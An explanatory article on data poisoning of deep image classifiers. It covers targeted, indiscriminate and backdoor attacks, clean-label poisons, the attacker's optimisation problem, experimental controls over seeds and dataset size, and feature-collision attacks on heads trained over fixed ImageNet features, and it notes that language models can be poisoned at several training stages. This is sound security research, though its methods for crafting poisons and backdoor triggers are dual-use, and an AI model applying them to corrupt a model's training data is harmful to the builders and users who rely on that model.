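# Data poisoning in deep learning: poisoned versus clean training data, and the case of features pretrained elsewhere

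## How a classifier learns from data, and what poisoning changes

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. People who train large models seldom know where all their data came from. For example, many of the web sources for Open Images, a public collection of about nine million pictures, are unknown. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

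How much harm poison can do, and how easily, depends on how the victim uses the data. Training a whole neural network on poisoned pictures lets the attacker influence everything the network computes. If the victim instead downloads a pretrained network and uses the poisoned pictures only to fit a new last layer, the attacker can influence far fewer parameters but can predict much more easily how they will change. Many of the best-known experiments poison only the data for that last layer, so their results may not hold for a network whose layers were all trained on poisoned data.

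### Training a classifier

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a program that sorts photographs into dogs and parrots. The builder collects a **training set** of photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with a label $y_i$, "dog" or "parrot". The program uses the pixels of a photograph to compute a probability for each class. These probabilities also depend on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written together as $\theta$.

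The **loss** measures how wrong the program is on one example. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the correct label. If a dog gets "dog" with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; with probability 0.1, it is 2.3. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

For a neural network no formula gives the best $\theta$ directly, so the builder uses **gradient descent**. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each step moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction:

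$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples in place of the full set, and training takes many thousands of steps.

The descent usually starts from **random initialization**, which sets all the weights to small random numbers, so two runs on the same photographs end in different networks. This makes an attack harder to measure, because a single run may succeed or fail by luck. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticize some poisoning experiments for using only one initialization or a single target image.

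A low loss on the training set proves little by itself, since a large network can memorise its examples. The builder therefore keeps back a **test set** of photographs not used in training and counts how many the finished program classifies correctly.

### Features, head and ImageNet

An image network has many layers, each of which computes its output from the output of the layer before. We can split the network just before the end into two parts, a **feature extractor** $f$ and a **head** $h$. The feature extractor turns a photograph $x$ into a vector of features $f(x)$. The head is usually a single linear layer. It multiplies the features by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, the head divides the space of feature vectors with a flat boundary, with dogs on one side and parrots on the other.

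The extractor is far larger than the head. ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, has about 11.2 million parameters in its extractor, which produces 512 features. A two-class head on top has 1,026 parameters, made up of 2 × 512 weights and two constants. Nearly all the work of training is learning good features, and a few hundred photographs of dogs and parrots are too few to learn them from.

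Many practitioners cannot afford large labelled datasets, so they reuse features from a network trained on other data (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*). One common source is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its most widely used version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog and several parrots. A network trained on these images already computes features that separate parrots from dogs, and many of its features, such as edges, textures and shapes, are useful for other pictures too. The builder can download the network, remove its 1,000-class head and train a new one on the dog and parrot photographs. ImageNet is then the **pretraining data**, and the dog and parrot photographs are the **downstream data**. Some extractors are pretrained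 without labels, by learning to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures.

### What the attacker changes

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting examples or modifying them. Write $D_c$ for the clean training set and $D_p$ for the **poisons**, the examples that the attacker has added or altered. If the attacker only adds examples, the gradient at every step has two parts:

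$$\nabla L(\theta) \propto \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla \ell(x,y;\theta) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \nabla \ell(x,y;\theta).$$

(If the attacker alters examples instead, the originals drop out of the clean sum.) The poison affects the model through the sum over $D_p$, which moves $\theta$ off the path that training would otherwise have taken. Even the clean photographs then contribute different gradients, because the network computes them at different parameters. The same procedure yields a clean model with parameters $\theta_c$ from the clean dataset and a poisoned model with parameters $\theta_p$ from the poisoned one. The effect of the attack is the difference in how those two models behave.

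People often confuse data poisoning with an **evasion attack**, which happens after training and changes an input rather than $\theta$. For example, someone might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera misreads it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning changes $\theta$, so the model may later misclassify a photograph that nobody has altered. An attacker with access to the model itself could also overwrite its weights directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

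### Three goals

Indiscriminate attacks, also called availability attacks, aim to make the classifier fail on as many test photographs as possible. The crude method is to swap labels in the training set, marking dogs as "parrot" and parrots as "dog", which tilts the boundary between the two classes. The victim tends to notice these attacks because the drop in accuracy shows up on a test set.

**Changing one classification.** In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one test example, the **target** $x_t$, and a wrong class for the model to assign to it. For example, the attacker might want the model to classify one photograph of a black dog as a parrot. The attacker wants the model to handle all other inputs as usual, so overall accuracy reveals almost nothing about the attack. Experimenters repeat the attack with many targets and report the **attack success rate**, the share of attempts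 in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted.

In a **backdoor** attack, the attacker puts a **trigger**, such as a small yellow sticker, on some training photographs and labels them all "parrot". The network learns to associate the sticker with parrots, so it classifies a dog with the sticker as a parrot but still classifies ordinary dogs correctly. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the test photograph, and NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both. But the attack works on any photograph with the sticker, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target image in advance.

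The first two goals are older than deep learning. Poisoning began in computer security, with attacks in 2006 on programs that generate signatures for internet worms. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) separated attacks on the training data from attacks that only probe a finished learner. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. The attack emails contained a dictionary's worth of ordinary words. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and retraining then raises the spam score of words that legitimate mail uses. Adding about a hundred attack emails to 10,000 others made the filter useless. A variant with words from one expected email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, could keep that email out of the inbox 90%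 of the time. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacked classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. The attack copied a training image, flipped its label, and shifted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the loss on held-out images, recomputing the classifier each time. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, adding one such image to 100 clean ones raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. In both experiments people had fixed the features beforehand (words for the filter, raw pixels for the digits), and training only set weights on them. Neural networks learn their features, so poison can affect those too. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) dates the first targeted and backdoor attacks to 2017. That may be right for neural networks, but the 2008 attack on a single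 expected email was already targeted.

### What the attacker may do and know

Poisoning is easy for an attacker who can rewrite the whole training set, so research on poisoning fixes a **budget**. The budget limits how many examples the attacker may add or alter, as a number or a share of the training set, and how far each may depart from the original. For images, a usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than some $\varepsilon$. Schwarzschild and colleagues use 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Some attacks make large changes to a few examples, while others make small changes to every example.

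The percentage of poisoned examples is a poor measure for comparing attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success depends strongly on the size of the dataset even when the percentage is held constant. The percentage also doesn't reflect how long each example is. In the spam experiment, when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

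A **clean-label attack** uses poisons that still look correctly labelled to a person. The attacker slightly alters a training photograph, the **base example**. The result might be a parrot with faint noise on it, labelled "parrot". NIST defines the term differently, as an attack by someone who cannot choose the labels. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, because a person who labels the picture will call it a parrot only if it looks like one. They can differ, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues show plainly distorted poisons from attacks published as clean-label, including a cat that nobody would recognise.

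In a **white-box** attack, the attacker knows the victim's model and, in the strictest version, the training data and procedure too. Biggio and colleagues assumed all of this, which they called generally unrealistic but useful as a worst case. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker doesn't have the model, so they craft the poisons on a substitute and hope they also work on the real one. The distinction is less clear when the victim uses pretrained features. If the victim uses a public ImageNet extractor, the attacker can download the same file and know almost the whole network before the victim has trained anything.

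### Three ways to train

Poisoned data acts through the gradient, so it can influence only the parameters that training updates. The builder of the dog and parrot classifier has three options.

| | Extractor starts from | Training updates | Parameters updated, two-class ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | random weights | $f$ and $h$ | about 11.2 million |
| Fine-tuning all layers | pretrained weights | $f$ and $h$ | about 11.2 million |
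| Training a head on fixed features | pretrained weights | $h$ only | 1,026 |

When the builder trains **from scratch**, the poisons can influence every parameter. They can affect which patterns the extractor learns, and therefore the features $f(x_t)$ of a target that the attacker never modified. Training from scratch also makes the attack harder to plan, because the builder's extractor will differ from the one the attacker used to design the poisons.

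**Fine-tuning all layers** exposes the same 11.2 million parameters, but they start from values that the pretraining data has already shaped. The builder typically trains briefly on a small dataset, so the features may not change much. The amount of change depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and an attack that relies on the old features could still work after a short run at a low learning rate but fail after a long one.

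With **fixed features**, the poisons can influence only the head. Each photograph has the same feature vector before and after training, whatever the attacker does to the other photographs. The head receives each poison as a vector and a label. The attacker can compute $f(x_t)$ in advance and place poisons near it in feature space, knowing that it won't change during training.

Fixing the extractor protects it only from poison in the downstream data. Someone who had poisoned the pretraining data could have shaped $f$ before the builder downloaded it. Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that this hasn't happened, asking what an attacker can do when the extractor is "fixed (and trustworthy)". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers have several chances to poison the training data of language models, because these models go through pretraining,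 fine-tuning and training on human preferences in turn.

These settings are easy to confuse because papers use "fine-tuning" differently. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, it means training a classifier on top of a fixed feature extractor. Lu and colleagues also keep the extractor fixed, but they use the word only when the head trains on the same dataset as the extractor, and call it transfer learning when the dataset is new. Schwarzschild and colleagues distinguish a "frozen feature extractor" from "end-to-end" fine-tuning, in which every layer changes. A claim that an attack works "under fine-tuning" may therefore concern training 1,026 parameters or 11 million.

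## Comparing a model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data

A model that misclassifies a photograph after training on poisoned data might have got it wrong even without the poison. To check, researchers train a second model by the same procedure on the clean data and test it on the same photograph.

Write $A$ for the training procedure, meaning everything the victim decides apart from the data: the architecture, the loss, the learning rate, the number of steps, any pretrained weights. The procedure takes a dataset and a random seed $s$, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, and returns parameters:

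$$\theta_c = A(D_c, s), \qquad \theta_p = A(D_c \cup D_p, s).$$

When a whole network is trained, comparing the two models' weights directly tells us little, because changing the random seed alone changes the weights a great deal. Experimenters instead compare the models' outputs, such as the label each model gives the target, or its accuracy on a test set.

### The attacker's problem

An attacker who wants the target $x_t$ to receive a wrong label $y_a$ must choose the poisons before the victim trains, and cannot touch the parameters directly. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, and Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as an optimization problem with another one inside it:

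$$\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \ell(x_t, y_a; \theta_p) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_p \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c \cup D_p} \ell(x,y;\theta).$$

The inner problem, after "where", is ordinary training, in which the victim minimizes the loss on whatever data they have, knowing nothing about $x_t$. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the set of poisons within the budget $\mathcal{C}$ that gives the trained model the smallest loss on $x_t$ when $y_a$ counts as the correct label. The poisons affect the attacker's loss only through $\theta_p$, so the attacker can't tell how good a set of poisons is without working out how it will affect the victim's training.

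Without a budget, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, as Geiping and colleagues point out. To attack overall accuracy, the attacker instead maximizes the average loss on ordinary test data, while the victim's training problem stays the same.

The $\arg\min$ is an idealization, because real training usually stops short of an exact minimum. The relevant $\theta_p$ is whatever $A$ returns.

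### An example small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a classifier takes single numbers as inputs, and training places its threshold midway between the means of class A and class B. The clean data are 0, 1 and 2 for class A and 8, 9 and 10 for class B, so the means are 1 and 9 and the threshold is 5. The classifier therefore assigns a target at 5.5 to class B.

Now the attacker adds one point at position $p$, labelled A. The mean of class A becomes $(3+p)/4$ and the threshold becomes

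$$t(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3+p}{4} + 9\right) = \frac{39+p}{8}.$$

This formula gives the result of the victim's training for every possible poison, so the attacker no longer has to solve one problem inside another. The target is classified as A if $t(p) > 5.5$, which means $p > 5$. A poison at 6 is therefore sufficient, since it moves the threshold to 5.625. The target itself is unchanged, and all six clean points are still on the correct side.

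If someone had added an ordinary A point at 1 instead, the threshold would have stayed at 5. Even an ordinary point at 2 would have moved it only to 5.125. This is a size-matched control, which adds as many examples as the attacker did, with the same label, but without the attacker's choice of position. It rules out the possibility that any seventh point would have flipped the target, which we couldn't do with only the clean and poisoned thresholds.

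The example also shows a trade-off within the attacker's budget, since using more poisons allows each one to be less conspicuous. A single poison must lie above 5, on B's side of the clean threshold, where a person checking labels might question it. With two poisons at the same position, the threshold is $(48+2p)/10$, and $p$ need only exceed 3.5, which is well on A's side of the clean threshold.

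### Why deep networks make the problem hard

Nobody has a formula like $t(p)$ for a deep network. For simpler models there is at least a good approximation. If the training loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it, then adding an example $(x_p, y_p)$ with a small weight $w$ shifts the parameters by about

$$\theta_p - \theta_c \approx -\,w\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x_p, y_p; \theta_c),$$

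where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta_c$. The gradient gives the direction in which the new example pushes, and $H$ measures how stiffly the rest of the data resists. Statisticians call this an influence function. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive it and note that its assumptions are unrealistic for deep learning. A deep network's loss has many low points, and which one training approaches depends on the seed.

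The attacker could instead follow the poison's effect through training step by step. Let $r_k$ be the derivative of the parameters after $k$ steps with respect to the poison's pixels. For gradient descent on $n$ examples,

$$r_{k+1} = (I - \eta H_k)\, r_k \;-\; \frac{\eta}{n}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_p} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_p, y_p; \theta_k).$$

The first term is the shift accumulated so far, stretched or shrunk by the curvature $H_k$ of the loss. The second term adds the poison's direct effect at the latest step. Huang and colleagues put the number of steps in their setting at roughly 100,000 and called the full problem intractable.

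That conclusion is now partly out of date. The obvious way to compute such a gradient is to store every intermediate result of training, which takes terabytes even for MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) instead save a few states of the network during training and rerun the steps between them. This gives exact gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters.

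But with standard training routines, exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless for choosing better poisons. The trained model's behaviour varies so erratically with its training data that the slope at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. Engstrom and colleagues had to alter the training routine, for example by widening the network and scaling down its final output, before the gradients became useful. Their poisons then cut accuracy from 92% to 78% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as plane, bird and dog.

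The attacker usually doesn't know the victim's seed either, so the realistic goal is an average over seeds:

$$\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\ell(x_t, y_a; A(D_c \cup D_p, s))\big].$$

Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single network fitted that network's weights and failed on newly initialized networks. An approximate solution that works on many networks can therefore be more useful than a perfect solution for one. Published attacks on networks trained from scratch use approximate methods such as gradient matching, in which the poisons produce a gradient similar to the one a mislabelled copy of the target would produce.

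### What has to stay the same

The two models must differ only in their data. The architecture and the learning rate are easy to keep the same, but if the victim would tune the learning rate on whatever dataset they have, then tuning is part of $A$, and the clean model's learning rate should be tuned the same way on the clean data.

Dataset size is harder to control because adding poisons enlarges the training set and, with a fixed number of passes through the data (epochs), increases the number of gradient steps. The natural control is to add the same number of unaltered base examples to the clean set. Research on which training examples matter most to a model has the same problem in reverse, because it deletes examples and retrains. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a study of image generators, therefore compares removing supposedly important images with removing the same number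 at random. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), random removal alone shifted the measured results by about 2 to 3%, which a reader would have attributed to the chosen images if there had been no control.

Attackers may also replace examples instead of adding them. In the threshold example, moving the existing A point from 2 to 6 puts the threshold at 5.667, a little further than adding a new point at 6, because there is one fewer clean point to hold the mean down. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real attacks, where replacing is easier for the attacker than adding because it removes clean data and slightly raises the poisoned share. Replacing also simplifies the comparison, because the clean training set already contains the base examples and is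 the same size as the poisoned one. Most targeted attacks in the literature replace examples, though Xu and colleagues concede that a realistic attacker would have no control over the clean set. A success rate measured by replacing examples may therefore be too high for an attacker who can only add them. Matching the poisoned percentage across studies isn't enough to make their success rates comparable, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success also depends on the size of the dataset.

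A further control, random noise of equal strength, is needed to show whether the attacker's design mattered or any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses poison to stop an intruder from learning an accurate model of a physical system. Across 30 independent training runs, the designed poison distorted the intruder's model more than random noise of the same average magnitude.

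The order of the examples also matters. Deleting one example normally changes every later batch, even if two runs use the same seed. *LoRIF* (2026), which measures how single training examples influence a small language model, avoids this by leaving the deleted example's place empty, so that its batch has seven examples instead of eight and the other batches stay the same. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Larger language models take more compute to train, but *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) still includes 24 matched clean models alongside 72 poisoned ones.

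### Random seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network on clean CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Overall accuracy varied little, averaging 94.42% with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but results on some individual images depended heavily on the run. The networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%.

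Suppose the target is the 36.2% image, and an experimenter picks two of these clean models at random and mistakes one for a poisoned model. The chance that the supposedly poisoned model gets the image wrong and the other gets it right is 0.362 × 0.638, or about 23%. That result would look like a successful attack, though neither model was poisoned. Most test images are far more stable than this one, but an experimenter who trains only one model of each kind can't tell whether the target is stable.

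For a network trained from scratch, then, the effect of an attack on a target is a difference of probabilities over seeds:

$$\Delta(x_t) = \Pr_s\big[\theta_p \text{ gives } y_a\big] - \Pr_s\big[\theta_c \text{ gives } y_a\big].$$

Suppose an experimenter trains eight poisoned models and eight clean ones, and seven of the poisoned models and one of the clean models give the attacker's label. The estimated effect is 7/8 − 1/8 = 3/4. If the poison did nothing, a split at least this uneven in the attacker's favour would occur about once in 200 such experiments, so the attack almost certainly had some effect. The size of that effect is less clear, because seven successes in eight are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about one half to nearly one.

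For one target bird, Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5% poisoned. All the clean networks put the target on the correct side of the line between "bird" and the attacker's label, "dog", and nearly all the networks with 5% poison put it on the wrong side. At 0.5%, the networks were split. In another test, they trained 300 networks with the same 500 poisons for the same bird, and the outcome varied between training runs, with the attack succeeding on about half of the networks.

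Mlodozeniec and colleagues generalize the idea by treating training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Changing the dataset changes this distribution, and can affect its spread as well as its mean. The researchers identified MNIST training images whose removal changed the spread of a model's outputs a great deal but the average only a little. A poison could likewise make the victim model's output on a target less predictable without pushing it reliably towards any one label.

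Giving both models the same seed is of limited help. Jordan repeated an earlier experiment in which a tiny change to the starting weights led to as much disagreement between networks as a completely new seed, and found that the result depended on how long training ran. A set of poisons is a much larger disturbance. Fixing all randomness also changes the question to how one particular model would have turned out on other data. *MAGIC* (2025) addresses that question for a fine-tuned language model, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual losses after random removals of 1% of the data. Such predictions are useful to an investigator who already has a suspicious model, but an attacker who can't see the seed or a builder who hasn't trained yet needs the probabilities of different outcomes across training runs.

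Most of the randomness disappears when the features are fixed and training updates only a linear head. Let $W$ be the head's weights. With the usual penalty on large weights (regularization), the loss is

$$J(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(W f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The first part is convex in $W$, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Adding the penalty makes the loss strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimum. Training that runs long enough reaches it, whatever the starting weights and the order of the examples. The clean and poisoned data therefore have one solution each, so each probability in $\Delta(x_t)$ is 0 or 1, and a single pair of models shows whether the attack on this target succeeds. In practice the result is only nearly deterministic, because victims may stop early or randomly crop and flip the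 images, which changes their features. Xu and colleagues therefore run each attack eight times when training from scratch but only once with a frozen extractor.

Targets and extractors still vary. Schwarzschild and colleagues drew one of ten pretrained networks, a new target and new base images in each of their 100 trials.

### Measuring the effect

The usual measure of an indiscriminate attack is the accuracy drop, which is the clean model's accuracy minus the poisoned model's on the same unaltered test set. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) train a clean baseline, then retrain under each poisoning condition. On MNIST, mislabeling 20% of the training images cut the accuracy of a linear classifier (logistic regression) from 90.05% to 83.00%, a drop of about seven points.

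Small drops in accuracy need more caution. For a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, accuracy fell by 0.55, 0.35 and 0.75 points when 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels were wrong. Those drops amount to 11, 7 and 15 of the 2,000 test images. The experiment used one fixed seed, so it doesn't show how many images would switch between right and wrong if the model were retrained on clean data with a different seed. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the seven-point drop, but it probably explains why the random forest's drop was smaller at 10% wrong labels than at 5%.

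Targeted attacks are measured by their success rate, but the definition of success varies. Huang, Geiping and Xu and their colleagues count a run as a success only if the model gives the target the attacker's chosen label. Huang and colleagues accept any wrong label when the attack aims only to hide the target's true class. When they attack overall accuracy, they use "success rate" for the rise in error over the clean baseline. A success rate of 5% may therefore mean that the attack succeeded on one target in twenty, or that the model makes five more mistakes per hundred images.

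For targeted and backdoor attacks, experimenters also check that accuracy on other inputs is unchanged. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, a backdoor in 5% of the MNIST training images made logistic regression give the attacker's label to 98.56% of the test images that carried the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary test images rose by 0.05 percentage points, or one image.

### Easy and hard targets

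An average success rate of 50% could mean that attacks on every target succeed half the time, or that attacks on half the targets always succeed and the rest always fail. Xu and colleagues measured how success varies between targets. They took the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to make a network assign each one to each of the nine other classes, for 900 attacks in total. They used gradient matching with 1% of the training set poisoned, and ran eight independent trials of each attack.

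The attacks on planes had a mean success rate of 78.94%. Of these attacks, 58.67% succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their trials. These figures cover a single class, but Huang and colleagues had already found that the success of another attack varied widely among 20 target planes.

Xu and colleagues then asked whether clean training runs alone could predict which targets are easy. Their reasoning is that an image whose label keeps changing during clean training lies near a boundary between classes, so a small push can move it across. They train $M$ clean networks for $N$ epochs each, note after every epoch whether the network gets the image right, and take the average:

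$$\text{EPA}(x_t) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network } m \text{ after epoch } k \text{ classifies } x_t \text{ correctly}\big].$$

EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks and 40 epochs. In each class, the 50 test images with the highest EPA scores and the 50 with the lowest were attacked towards every wrong label, for a total of 72,000 attack runs. For plane images, 47.28% of runs succeeded on high-scoring images and 93.83% on low-scoring ones.

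Some of the success on low-scoring images isn't due to the poison. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and wrong label, a clean model already gave the target the attacker's label, and Xu and colleagues leave these pairs out of a later analysis. But a clean model's mistakes can't explain much of the 93.83% success rate, because it gives each image only one label and so can match at most one of the nine wrong labels, or about 11%.

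The gap also appeared with fixed features. Xu and colleagues trained a linear head on a frozen extractor and used only targets that every clean run classified correctly at the end of training. Without poisoning, the attack success rate was therefore zero. Bullseye polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, succeeded on 49.8% of the high-scoring targets and 94.7% of the low-scoring ones.

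In a test with ten low-scoring and ten high-scoring targets, using networks trained from scratch, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on low-scoring targets with 0.1% of the data poisoned. It succeeded 72.5% of the time on high-scoring targets with 5% poisoned, fifty times as much. The clean model's final confidence was not a substitute for the score. In one comparison, the network's average confidence was above 99.8% for both groups of planes, but the attack succeeded on 46.8% of the high-scoring group and 90.5% of the low-scoring group.

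EPA is a weak predictor for ordinary targets, at least under gradient matching. For 200 randomly chosen plane images, the correlation between score and success rate was −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Under Bullseye polytope the correlation was stronger, at −0.511. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. In one test there it reversed, and gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of the high-scoring targets but only 25% of the low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had learned too little from 500 images per class. EPA therefore separates the extremes on CIFAR-10, but builders can't yet use it to determine which of their own images are safe.

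EPA also ignores which wrong label the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues start from the clean parameters and measure how large a single gradient step must be before the model gives the target the attacker's label:

$$\delta = \min\big\{\eta > 0 : \theta_c - \eta\,\nabla \ell(x_t, y_a; \theta_c) \text{ gives } x_t \text{ the label } y_a\big\}.$$

This estimates, without crafting any poison, how far $\theta_p$ must lie from $\theta_c$. In eight of the ten classes, the average distance was shorter for the wrong label that was easiest to induce than for the one that was hardest. The reverse was true for cats and horses, and in every class the distances varied more from target to target than between the two labels.

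Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an attack on the hardest targets, because security analysis is based on the worst case. Hard targets are a good test of a method's strength, since even a weak method may succeed on an image that clean networks can barely classify. But they are the worst case for the attacker. The worst case for the victim is an attacker who is free to choose and picks the easiest target, and Xu and colleagues themselves advise defenders to protect the images with the lowest scores first. An attack that fails on every hard target could still seriously threaten a system with many easy ones.

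Many attackers can't choose their target, though. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. If that bag resembles a random draw from the test set, the average success rate is the attacker's chance of getting it through. Averages also help in comparing methods. Earlier experimenters had often picked a few pairs of classes, such as birds and dogs, which risks misjudging an attack if those pairs happen to be easy or hard. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Geiping and colleagues draw targets and classes at random and run competing methods on the same draws. They usually draw only ten, and the standard errors reach almost 13 percentage points, so small differences between the methods' averages mean little. Reporting each target's success rate beside the mean would require no extra runs and would let readers look up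 the cases that matter to them.

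## Poisoning a classifier that uses fixed features learned from ImageNet

When the victim downloads an extractor and trains only a new head on top of it, the clean and poisoned models share nearly all their parameters. Write $\phi$ for the extractor's weights and $W$ for the head's. Then

$$\theta_c = (\phi, W_c), \qquad \theta_p = (\phi, W_p).$$

The attack is therefore on a linear classifier that takes feature vectors $f(x)$ as its inputs, and these are the same in both models.

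This makes the comparison between the two models much easier to work out. For a linear model trained with squared error, Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, even write the clean and poisoned solutions side by side as formulas. Put the $n$ feature vectors in the columns of a matrix $F$ and the labels, +1 or −1, in a vector $y$. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, training gives

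$$w = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}FF^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} F y.$$

The same formula gives $w_c$ for the clean data and $w_p$ for the poisoned data. An attacker who knows the rest of the training set can compute the victim's head for any candidate poison.

Training only the head is still common because it takes little compute. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes it as the simplest form of transfer learning and a widely used baseline, although it was the least accurate of the strategies the paper compared.

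Linear classifiers can be fragile even when the attacker can change only the training labels, not the pictures. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, they found a 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 after two training labels were changed. Finding the smallest sufficient number of labels is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases. But their measure counts the changes needed for *some* linear classifier to fit the changed labels and misclassify the target, and the victim might train a different one. An attacker who alters pictures can make *every* linear classifier that fits the training data misclassify the target.

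### Why a feature collision works

Suppose the attacker finds a picture $p$ that looks like a member of the base class, the class whose label $y_a$ the attacker wants the target to receive, but has exactly the target's features, $f(p) = f(x_t)$. Then for any head $h$,

$$h(f(x_t)) = h(f(p)).$$

The head receives the same vector for the poison and the target, so it gives them the same label. If training produces a head that gives the poison its own label $y_a$, the target gets $y_a$ as well. This proof holds whether or not the head is linear and however the victim trained it, as long as the head fits the poison's label and the two pictures still have equal features after training. Fixed features guarantee the second condition. If the victim trains all layers, the extractor may come to give the two pictures different features.

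A small example shows how a poison can look like one class but have the features of the other. Let each "picture" have two pixels, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and let the extractor compute a single feature, $f(x) = 100\,x_1$, which is very sensitive to the first pixel and doesn't depend on the second. The base-class training points have features 1, 2 and 3, and the target-class points have 7, 8 and 9. The target is $x_t = (0.06, 1)$, with feature 6. The victim maximizes the margin by putting the threshold halfway between the nearest points of the two classes, at $(3+7)/2 = 5$. The target's feature is above this threshold, so the clean model classifies it correctly.

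The attacker changes the base example $(0.02, 0)$ to $(0.06, 0)$. This poison is 0.04 away from its base and 1 away from the target, so anyone comparing the raw pixels would give it the base label, but its feature is now 6. The base class then has features 1, 2, 3 and 6, which moves the threshold to $(6+7)/2 = 6.5$, and the target is misclassified. All six clean points are still classified correctly. Adding an ordinary base point with feature 2 instead, as a size-matched control, would have left the threshold at 5.

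The attack fails if the head doesn't fit the poison. Suppose the victim instead puts the threshold midway between the class means. The clean threshold is still 5, but adding the poison moves it only to 5.5. The poison and the target still have identical features, but the head misclassifies the poison, so the target keeps its correct label. With this rule, the attacker would need four copies of the poison, which would move the threshold to about 6.14.

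On the other hand, a linear head doesn't need an exact collision. Let $g_j(v) = (w_a - w_j)\cdot v + b_a - b_j$ be the lead of the attacker's class over class $j$ at feature vector $v$, where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of each class. Then

$$g_j(f(x_t)) \;\ge\; g_j(f(p)) - \|w_a - w_j\|\,\|f(x_t) - f(p)\|.$$

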